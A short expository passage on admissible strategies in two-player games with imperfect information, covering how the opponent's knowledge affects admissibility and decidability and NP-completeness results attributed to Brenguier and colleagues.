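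Simultaneous moves also hide information, but only briefly, because the players see where the token goes before they choose again. The contents of the box, by contrast, can stay hidden for as long as player 1 waits.

Player 1's admissible strategies also depend on what player 2 knows. Player 1 has the most admissible strategies when player 2 sees everything, because a well-informed opponent can respond to small differences between two strategies. This makes it harder for one strategy to do at least as well as the other in every case.

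For omega-regular objectives, Brenguier and colleagues show how to decide whether player 1 has an admissible strategy if player 2 sees everything or knows more than player 1. When neither player knows more than the other, they can check whether a given finite-memory strategy is admissible, but they leave open whether an algorithm can decide if an admissible strategy exists. Games that end after a fixed number of moves always have an admissible strategy, but even simple questions about which strategies are admissible are NP-complete.
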